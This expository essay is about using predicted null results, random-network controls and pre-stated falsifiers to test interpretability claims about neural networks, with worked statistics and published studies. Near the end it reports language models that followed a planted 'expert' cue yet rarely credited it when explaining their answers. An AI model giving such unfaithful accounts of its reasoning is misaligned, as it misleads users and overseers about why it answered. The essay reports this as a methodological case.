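# Predicted null results as tests of interpretability claims

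## What a predicted null result is and why it counts as evidence

A predicted null result is a finding of no effect that researchers derived from a hypothesis before running the experiment. Epidemiologists, economists and laboratory biologists use such results to check whether an effect comes from the cause they suspect. In AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, the hypotheses are usually claims that some internal part of a model represents a concept or does a particular job. Researchers mostly support these interpretability claims with positive results, showing either that they can read the concept off the network or that interfering with the part changes the model's behaviour.

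Positive results in interpretability research tend to have more than one explanation. A model's behavior may change after an intervention because the researcher found the part responsible for that behavior, or because almost any interference would have had a similar effect. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher tests a condition in which the effect should vanish if the claim is true and persist if the rival explanation is true.

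### Reading and changing a sentiment direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and much interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, is a convenient example because people can score it easily.

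Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in two families of fairly small models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They wrote template film reviews with either positive or negative words in the gaps, recorded the activations, and tried five ways of finding a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest subtracts the average activation over negative words from the average over positive words. Another uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Their probe was a logistic regression, which combines the activation a with a list of learned weights w and outputs 1/(1 + exp(−w·a)) as the probability that the word is positive. The weights give the direction. The five methods gave largely similar directions. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the cosine similarity between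 any two of them (1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular) was between 0.73 and 0.99, while the similarity between a random direction and any of the five was at most about 0.02.

A probe can show that information about sentiment is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene. One way is to add a multiple of the sentiment direction to the activations while the model writes. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. When Tigges and colleagues steered a model that was continuing an enthusiastic film review, larger pushes in the negative direction made the continuations more negative. Another way is ablation, which removes a component or direction to see what the model loses. To ablate a direction v of length 1, researchers replace each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes only the part of h that lies along v. Ablating the sentiment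 direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active, without choosing a concept in advance. Labeling a feature "praise" is an interpretability claim, and so is saying that a circuit, a set of connected components, computes the sentiment of a review.

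Repeating an intervention with a random direction helps test whether any sufficiently large change to the activation would have changed the output. In one of the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues replaced the activation's value along a sentiment direction with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. Their most effective direction scored between 47% and 110% on four measures of how far the model's verdict then moved towards the opposite one. A random direction put through the same procedure scored between 0.0% and 0.6%.

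### Predicted nulls and failed searches

A predicted null differs from the null hypothesis of textbook statistics, which is usually that nothing is going on and which the researcher hopes to reject. In *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, Trott complains that many experiments in cognitive science reject a null that nobody believed, and compares them to testing whether an anvil and a feather are equally likely to break a glass cup. Trott would prefer experiments in which the theory itself predicts no difference, so that finding a difference counts against the theory. Better still is what the biophysicist John Platt called strong inference, where two theories compete and either outcome counts against one of them. A predicted null is a design of this type.

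A predicted null result differs from an effect that someone looked for and did not find. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, reports an example of the latter. Radwan built a "valence axis" (valence is the pleasant-to-unpleasant side of emotion) from about 450 short passages written around nine emotions, by averaging the activations for each emotion and taking the line along which the nine averages spread out most. Adding this axis during generation steered the sentiment of the output in Llama and Mistral models. In Qwen and Gemma models it had no detectable effect, and the correlation between the amount added and the resulting sentiment stayed below 0.05. This failure can't count as support for the claim that the axis carries sentiment, because the claim gave no reason to expect it. The failure could mean that the claim is wrong for those models, that the axis is readable there but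 useless for steering (Radwan's view), or that the experiment was too weak.

The same paper reports seven tests in which the recipe did little or no better than chance on categorical concepts, such as classes of object, and Radwan concludes that it works only for continuous attributes like valence. If Radwan had predicted this limit before running the tests, the failures would have been successful predictions, but the paper does not say whether that happened. Without an advance prediction, the failures still show where the recipe applies, but they are a much weaker test of the claim.

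One way to set up a predicted null for a sentiment vector is to specify a negative condition in advance, keeping the vector but choosing an outcome or a set of inputs that the concept should not affect. For example, adding a sentiment vector should not change a model's answers to arithmetic questions. Laboratory scientists use the same kind of control. In *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) imagine an experiment on whether the caffeine in coffee raises blood pressure, and suggest body flexibility as an outcome that coffee should not affect.

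Random and shuffled controls keep the task but remove the concept. The experimenter steers with a random direction, or randomly assigns the "positive" and "negative" labels to the texts before training the probe. The procedure for generating these controls, called the null family, determines which properties they share with the originals (such as vector length) and therefore which rival explanations they can rule out.

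Researchers can also keep the vector, prompts and scoring the same but disable the proposed mechanism, which should make the effect disappear. Suppose someone thinks that a vector added at layer 10 works through the sentiment direction. If they remove that direction at every later layer, the model's writing should no longer shift. If it still does, the vector was working through some other mechanism.

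### How much a null is worth

It may seem odd that "nothing happened" can support a claim that something is there. The explanation is a general rule of probability. Take a claim, a rival, and a result. The result multiplies the odds of the claim against the rival by the likelihood ratio:

P(result given claim) / P(result given rival)

A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. A result that is equally probable under both favours neither, even if it looks striking.

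In this example with invented numbers, the claim is that a vector encodes negative sentiment, so adding it makes a model's writing more negative. The rival explanation, generic disruption, is that adding any vector of that length damages the writing, and the scorer tends to mark damaged writing as negative. The sentiment score becomes more negative with probability 0.9 under the claim and 0.6 under generic disruption, so observing this shift gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in favor of the claim. The experimenter then adds a random vector of the same length. Under the claim, this should do little, so the score stays flat with probability 0.9, with the other 0.1 allowing for noise and unlucky draws. Under generic disruption, it stays flat with probability 0.1. A flat score therefore gives a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favor of the claim.

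Someone who started at even odds would give the claim a probability of 60% after the shift alone and about 93% after both results. If the random vector had shifted the writing too, the ratio for the control result would have been 0.1/0.9, and the probability would have dropped to about 14%.

Multiplying 1.5 by 9 assumes that the two results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim or its rival is true, the first result gives no further information about the second. Experiments that share a model, a set of prompts and a scorer will often violate this assumption. Suppose a second random vector also has no effect. If the two null results were independent, each would contribute a factor of 9, for a combined factor of 81. But if the first vector had no effect only because the steering strength was too low to change anything, the second will have no effect for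 the same reason, and the two results together provide little more evidence than the first alone.

*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) applies the same arithmetic to placebo tests in the social sciences, which check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold but might well be present if they don't. Such a test is informative only if it is more likely to find the association when the assumptions are false than when they are true. In the example above, a scorer too crude to register any shift might show a flat line 90% of the time under either hypothesis, and the ratio would then be 1 instead of 9. This is why experimenters also run positive controls, which are cases with a known effect, such as a drug known to raise blood pressure in the coffee experiment. Eggers and colleagues treat their formula as a guide to reasoning and don't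 usually expect anyone to compute it, because the chance of finding the association when the assumptions are false depends on exactly how they fail.

The ratio also depends on which rival claim is in the denominator. Valence is easy to confuse with arousal, the difference between calm and intense. Radwan ran into this problem with a network trained on brain recordings, where the nine-emotion recipe put joy and fear on the same side, as an arousal axis would. If a supposed sentiment vector in a language model really encoded arousal, a random vector would stay flat just as reliably as it does under the sentiment claim. The ratio would be 1, so the control could not distinguish the two claims. Separating them requires a different null. For example, a sentiment probe should find no difference between calm and excited texts of equal sentiment.

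### Counting random draws

The worked example reduced the random control to a single flat-or-not result. With many random directions one can ask how often a direction drawn at random does as well as the real one. Draw B of them, run the same intervention with each, and count the number b whose effect is at least as extreme as that of the concept direction. The Monte Carlo p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

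*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why one is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. If the concept direction were nothing special, it and the B random directions would be B + 1 draws from the same distribution, and the concept direction would be equally likely to hold any rank among them. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value that B random draws can give.

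Researchers often compute b/B instead, which can be exactly zero. The error is tiny for one test but serious for many. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Around 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has any real connection to the condition under study. Corrections for multiple testing don't help, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Testing 30,000 SAE features for a link to sentiment would have the same problem.

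The usual problem with steering and ablation tests is too few random draws. When Radwan ablated the valence axis in the model Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier reading the model's activations fell from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is about chance. Ablating random directions lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Radwan reports the result as 196 standard deviations above the null, but drew only three random directions, so the lowest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/4. The figure of 196 comes from dividing the drop by a standard deviation estimated from those three draws. It implies a tiny probability only if the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution far into the tail, which three draws can't check.

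I don't think anyone would put a gap of 37 points against 0.1 down to luck.

A gap that large is convincing by eye, but three draws are too few to show how rare such damaging directions are. Nineteen draws would have lowered the smallest possible p-value to 0.05. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* lists 19, 99 and 999 among the numbers of draws that give a test at exactly the 5% level.

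Another common mistake is to report that the real effect was statistically significant and the control effect was not, without reporting the difference between them. Gelman (2018) often sees this with placebo tests, and objects that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. Suppose a sentiment vector shifts a score by 8 points and a control vector shifts it by 4, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first effect is significant at the 5% level. But the difference between them is 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7 if the errors are independent, which is far from significant.

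### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science advances through attempts to refute conjectures, because one contrary observation can disprove a general theory but no number of favourable ones can prove it. In practice, a single contrary observation is rarely conclusive. Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, discusses the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that there is an error but not where it is. If a random direction unexpectedly makes a model's writing more negative, the sentiment claim may be false, but the scorer may also be faulty, or the vector far too long.

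Mayo argues that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a severe test. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis would have done worse on the test if it were false. A steering experiment without a control does poorly on the second requirement, because generic disruption would often have produced the same shift. A likelihood ratio isn't enough on this view, because showing that one hypothesis fits better than another falsifies neither, and both may be wrong. Mayo doesn't require that a prediction always precede the data, because the main concern is how reliably the procedure would have exposed an error. A researcher may use the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it, provided that the test could still have caught a mistake.

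Economists use a similar test called placebo analysis. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the standard form, which repeats the main analysis on an outcome that the treatment is known not to affect and checks whether the estimate is close to zero. Political scientists use it too. Eggers and colleagues cite a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas, who found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties. Those precincts might have leaned that way anyway, so Peisakhin and Rozenas also looked at reception of Russian sports channels, and at Ukrainians with satellite television who didn't rely on the terrestrial signal. Better reception didn't go with more support for the pro-Russian side in either case. A random steering vector serves the same purpose as the sports channels, because it is the same kind of signal without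 the relevant content.

Sometimes a placebo analysis counts against the claim. Several observational studies had linked PPIs, a class of heartburn drug, to pneumonia. In an article quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Methods* post, Vinay Prasad and Anupam Jena pointed out that similar analyses also linked the drugs to chest pain, urinary tract infections, osteoarthritis and deep vein thrombosis. A heartburn drug is unlikely to cause all of these, so it became more plausible that some unmeasured trait of the patients or their doctors also explained the link to pneumonia. A famous example from neuroscience is a brain scan of a dead salmon.

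The corresponding idea in psychology is discriminant validity. For example, a questionnaire for depression should not measure anxiety. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this into a statistical test of whether a predictive algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it was not meant to predict. A sentiment probe that predicted review length as accurately as sentiment would fail such a test.

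Epidemiologists have given the fullest account of what makes a good negative control. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say that the control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and must be open to the same biases as the real comparison. Both conditions apply to interpretability. A random vector one-tenth the length of the sentiment vector meets the first condition because it has no sentiment in it, but fails the second because it disturbs the model far less, so a null result from it would mean very little. Bots and colleagues add that a null can mislead because the study has too little data or because two biases happen to cancel out, and they advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as null. Researchers may also leave out placebo tests that went the wrong way, a concern that Dreber, Johannesson and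 Yang investigated in top economics journals. Published controls often come with little justification. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to address, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

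## The case for comparing every finding with a randomised network

Some interpretability researchers think that any finding about a trained network should be checked by running the same method on a network of the same design with random weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts them, so a network with random weights has learned nothing. If the method returns the same explanation for both networks, the explanation is not evidence about anything the trained network learned.

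### A brain scan of a dead fish

The comparison gets its nickname from a study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

A typical scan of this kind contains about 130,000 voxels (small cells), and the usual analysis tests each one separately for a change in signal while the photographs are on screen. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, at which noise alone would make around 130 voxels in a full volume appear active. They found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, both clusters disappeared, and no active voxels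 appeared even at much looser thresholds.

A dead fish can't read emotions, so the experiment tested the analysis, which many researchers were using on people. About a quarter of 260 comparable studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had skipped the correction, as had 33 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session. The fish study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a blog post at Scientific American, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits it with changing how researchers think about correcting brain-scan results.

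### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

A well-known early use of the idea in AI concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of making them. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation alters this calculation by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the layers. GradCAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

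Adebayo and colleagues took trained classifiers, including Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and replaced their weights with random ones. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked down until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps in Inception. At each step they recomputed the saliency maps for the same images and measured how similar they were to the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random.

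In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on a set of training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images this network did no better than guessing, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. They compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of the diagnoses stays the same, it did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

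Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a random network can produce a sensible-looking map because the map picks up edges in the input image. They note that edge detectors, classical image-processing tools that use no trained model, produce strikingly similar pictures. They also show that in a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units around that pixel are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch of sky and changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline appears in the map even if the filter is random. Someone who sees the bird in the map may mistake it for evidence that the classifier relied on the bird.

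Some methods passed or failed depending on the measure of similarity. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled copies of the image, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Its maps stayed correlated with the originals if one ignored the sign of each pixel's score, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

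*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later questioned how much a failure proves, arguing that a partly randomised network often retains much of what the original computed. For example, if the trained lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so an accurate explanation shouldn't have changed much. They also showed that maps of pure noise score almost perfectly on the test, because noise never resembles other noise. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient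 at predicting the effect of blurring parts of an image.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a task in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passes the sanity check on this task.

The basic argument holds despite these criticisms, but it needs a null network that lacks what the explanation is about. That is easy to get wrong. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the same layer-by-layer test to an image transformer, but what it calls full randomisation leaves the weights that control where the model's attention goes at their trained values.

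### A general test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test for any interpretability method. It defines a dead salmon as a case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that can't contain the relevant mechanism. Besides saliency maps, it lists probes, circuits and SAEs among the methods that have produced plausible findings on random networks.

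Méloux and colleagues give an example using BERT, a language model, with all its weights random. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation at each layer. Several correlations passed p < 0.05 without correction, as the salmon's voxels had passed their threshold. They consider this the easy kind of dead salmon, because correcting for the number of tests removes it. In harder cases, the effect is so far above chance that no correction will remove it, but a random network also shows it.

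To run the test, the researcher chooses a score for the explanation. For a probe, this could be accuracy on examples outside its training set. For a circuit, it could be how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and for a saliency map, how well the map predicts the effects of interventions. The researcher then generates B null networks, repeats the whole method on each one (including training a new probe), and counts the number b that score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is again (1 + b)/(B + 1), with random networks in place of random directions.

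Méloux and colleagues write that no dead salmons can remain if the null networks are fully random, which is a little too strong. At a 5% threshold, about one random network in twenty will still pass, and testing every layer separately brings back the multiple-comparisons problem of the original salmon study. The base version of BERT has twelve layers, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.0042. Reaching that takes at least 239 null networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer, because it is a single test.

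Full randomisation is one of several nulls that Méloux and colleagues suggest, and each tests something different. Several involve the embeddings, the learned vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens before the first layer.

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | The architecture and the input | Does the result require any training? |
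| Random layers above trained embeddings | The architecture and the learned token vectors | Does the result require more than the embeddings? |
| One block of layers made random | All other trained weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the earlier part of training | Does the result require the later part of training? |
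| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the probe have scored as well on meaningless labels? |

The prediction for each null depends on the claim. Rotating the activations turns every direction into another direction that a new linear probe can find just as easily, so a claim that sentiment lies along some direction should survive the rotation. A claim that a particular neuron tracks sentiment should not, because each neuron now carries a mixture of what many neurons carried before.

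Most of these nulls take little compute. A hundred random networks need no training, so the only work is running the data through each one and fitting a hundred extra probes. Neuroscientists can't do the equivalent, which would be to make a hundred brains with identical anatomy and no experience.

Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call the test a low bar. Much of their paper is about a different problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. This can happen, for example, when either of two pathways would be enough to produce the output.

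### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time.

For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 IMDb sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. All the layers of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, which many papers would report as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so training may add something there that 1,000 sentences are too few to confirm. The result also applies only to evidence from probes. Tigges and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they ablated a sentiment direction in other models, and this test doesn't address that kind of evidence.

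Probing for parts of speech gave a more favourable result. The probe labels each token in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and earlier work had found that its accuracy peaks in BERT's middle layers. Méloux and colleagues found the same peak using 500 sentences. The effects were large compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, but considerably smaller compared with random networks, and only the middle layers remained significantly better than those networks.

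The remaining experiment revisits a prominent claim about world models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave language models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the Llama-2 models, the predictions accounted for 88% to 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places the probes had not seen (R² of 0.88 to 0.91). They concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model."

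Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m, the smallest model that Gurnee and Tegmark had tested. For their null, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which let them measure what the trained layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network.

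This supports Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that the model learns something about where places are. But the figure of 25 is a poor measure of how much it learns, because random networks score so similarly that even a small improvement amounts to many standard deviations. Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement over the random baseline as slight. Nearly half of the variation in the coordinates was already predictable before the first layer ran.

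The gain is much larger in a bigger model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, notes that Gurnee and Tegmark probed only from the first layer onwards, and adds the missing measurement of the embeddings for Llama-2-7B. The embedding of a name's last token gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a later layer. Most of the improvement comes from placing names in the right country. Guessing the average location of each place's true country would give 0.96 or 0.97, and within countries even Llama-2 orders places poorly. Gurnee and Tegmark had raised the possibility that the model has learned countries rather than coordinates. Comparison with a random network can't settle that, because a random network hasn't learned either one.

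### What random layers leave intact

A random network's activations contain information about its input, whereas a dead salmon has no information about the photographs in front of it. Even if every weight in a language model is random, including the embeddings, the word "dreadful" gets the same random vector every time it occurs. When a researcher averages the activations over a review, each word affects the average in a fairly consistent way, and a probe with enough examples can learn to associate the effect of "dreadful" with negative reviews. The probe is then a word-counting classifier, and the network has only scrambled the text in a way that the probe can undo.

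So failing the test doesn't show that the information is absent. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no layer can hold more information about a target than the input does. In this technical sense, the name "Nairobi" already determines the city's coordinates. Training can only put that information into a form that a simple probe can read.

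Researchers noticed that untrained networks do well on probing tasks in 2018, the same year Adebayo and colleagues published their tests. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau et al., 2018) found that an untrained network scored very well by using the word vectors in its input, and that its random weights also gave it a crude record of word order. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, older networks that read one word at a time. Probes on the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model at identifying parts of speech, and within 8 points on a harder task with over a thousand grammatical categories.

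Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and the labels that went with them. If so, the untrained network should do badly when the probe has few examples to memorise. When the probes were trained on 1% of the examples, the untrained network scored below every trained model and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label. They also trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones at this task.

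The same thing happens in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), random models did better than always guessing the most common answer but far worse than trained models. Scrambling the random models' input changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests the probes relied almost entirely on which words were present. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three recent models and in random copies of each. The random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings that survive the random layers.

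Méloux and colleagues accept all this. They say that the layers of BERT that failed the parts-of-speech test do contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is in the token embeddings and survives random layers. They want researchers to report the gain from training, which is the trained network's score minus that of a matched random network. For the sentiment probe, this means researchers can still claim that BERT's activations contain information about sentiment, but they need better evidence to claim that BERT has learned to represent it.

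A random network isn't always the most demanding baseline. Random layers lowered the place score in Pythia-160m from 0.45 to 0.38, so a trained layer that only passed the embeddings along intact would have scored higher than the random ones. Garg instead tests how well simple features of the input predict the target without a language model. Predicting location from counts of short letter sequences in place names gives an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, presumably because spelling reflects language and language reflects region. Llama-2 still does much better, closing 63% to 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score on world and US places. For places in New York City, where names often contain a borough or a street number, the spelling baseline is 0.33. The published probes score 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest, so they are no clear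 evidence that the models have a map of the city.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a useful contrast would be a target that a linear probe can't read off the tokens. Othello comes close, because placing a disc flips some of the opponent's discs, so the state of the board depends on the whole sequence of moves. Earlier researchers had trained a network on these sequences and probed it for the board state. Garg built a baseline that records who placed each disc but ignores the flips. It correctly identifies whether a square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's 81% of the time, compared with 99% for a linear probe on the trained network. When the probe classifies squares as black, white or empty instead, it scores 74%, which is above chance (46%) but below the baseline (80%).

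## The case for stating in advance what would refute the claim

A researcher who compares a finding with a random network can still choose the null and the score, and can reword the claim after seeing the results. Some researchers therefore think a control is weak evidence unless the author said beforehand what result would refute the claim.

Suppose someone claims that a vector encodes sentiment, then finds that adding it also changes the model's answers to arithmetic questions. They could give up the claim, decide that the vector encodes confidence instead, or decide that arithmetic was a poor control and geography would be a better one. Any of these might be correct, but the arithmetic questions test the claim only if some result on them would have led the person to give it up.

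Choosing which control to report after seeing the results weakens the evidence. In the earlier invented example, a flat score from a random vector had a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.1 under generic disruption, a ratio of 9. Suppose the researcher tries five such independent controls and reports one that came out flat. The probability of getting at least one flat score is almost 1 under the claim and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, under generic disruption. The ratio drops to about 2.4, but a reader who sees only the reported control will still use 9.

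For Mayo, the date of a prediction matters less than whether the procedure could have caught an error. But readers usually can't see the procedure, only the controls reported in the paper. A dated prediction is one of the few ways to show them that no other controls were run and left out.

### An old complaint about interpretability

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability papers seldom specified null and alternative outcomes, and that attractive pictures gave readers a feeling of understanding that nobody had checked. Their two case studies were saliency maps and the habit of explaining a network through individual neurons that respond to one kind of input.

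A famous neuron in an LSTM responded to sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated it and found that the network could still detect sentiment about as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation has limits, because it removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it. In a separate study, they had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks mostly performed well without such neurons, and some performed better.

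They also show how to turn a vague hypothesis about selective neurons into a testable one:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons | Some might exist by chance, or exist without mattering |
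| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | An experiment could contradict this |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on directions that span many neurons, ablating those should do more damage | Two rival hypotheses predict different results |

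Even the strong version includes no numbers, so a researcher who found a small drop in accuracy, loosely related to selectivity, could still argue that the result supports the claim or that it refutes it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods based on interventions come closer to this standard, but that many current claims still fall short. Intervening on one feature often changes several behaviours, and the same intervention may work on some inputs and fail on others. In one of the paper's examples, researchers had identified an SAE feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Someone could now say that the feature represents refusal in chats. That may be true, but it is a new claim and needs its own test.

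### What a usable falsifier contains

A falsifier is a result that the researcher has agreed will count against the claim. A usable falsifier specifies a condition to test, a measure and a numerical threshold, and the researcher records it with a date before collecting the data.

*Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, part of an online guide to judging claims about circuits, gives the example of a claim that one component in the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small is a main cause of the model choosing verbs that agree with their subjects. To test this, the researcher will swap part of that component's activation between prompts and count how often the output changes as the claim predicts, using 200 held-out prompts and three random seeds. The claim is wrong if the score doesn't beat that of a random vector by at least 0.10 in at least two of the seeds.

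The guide contrasts this with "The circuit is real unless ablation fails." A researcher can rescue that claim from any failure by adding more components to the circuit. The guide also rejects promises to revisit the claim if the circuit doesn't generalise, because they specify no measure or threshold. Where different methods give different circuits, the researcher has to specify in the falsifier which method decides.

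A predicted null result needs a numerical threshold, set in advance, for what counts as no effect. For example, a researcher testing a sentiment vector might predict that adding it at layer 10, at a strength already chosen using film reviews, will change accuracy on 500 arithmetic questions by less than 2 percentage points. A change of 5 points or more would refute the claim, and anything in between would be inconclusive. Without the 2-point threshold, the researcher could call almost any result null, especially with few questions.

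### A rule that rejected the largest effect

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a language model that explains an earlier answer reuses the computation that produced the answer or makes up a plausible story. The models answered multiple-choice questions that each began by stating that an expert had picked a certain option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choices, one model credited the cue in 6.4% of cases and the others in under 2%.

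The cue could have influenced the explanation without being mentioned, so Eftekharizadeh examined the model's activations. For each pair of options, he fitted a direction that separated activations under one cue from those under the other. He then either ablated that direction or replaced the activation's value along it with the value under the other cue. He measured how far this moved the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

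He compared each effect with two controls. One was a random direction drawn to resemble typical activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so it reflected everything about the procedure except which option the expert had named. A positive result had to meet conditions that he fixed before opening the test data. The effect of the real direction had to be distinguishable from zero, and the ratio

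R = |effect of control direction| / |effect of cue direction|

had to be below 0.50, with the whole 95% confidence interval under that line. The control's own effect also had to lie within 0.10 of zero.

None of the three main models passed. Llama-3.2-3B's failure was the most instructive. A model of the cue's effect explained about 95% of the variation in the activations it was meant to predict. Ablating the direction had the largest effect in the study, though only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue. For all three seeds, this effect was clearly larger than that of ablating the random direction, but ablating the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it. A researcher free to choose the control afterwards could have reported the random one and claimed success. Scrambling also changes which options the procedure compares with each other, so the scrambled control was imperfect,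 and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is not established.

The rules set in advance also prevented a premature claim about a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating the cue direction had a small effect, distinguishable from zero, on the data used to choose the design, but on the test data the effect had the opposite sign and was indistinguishable from zero.

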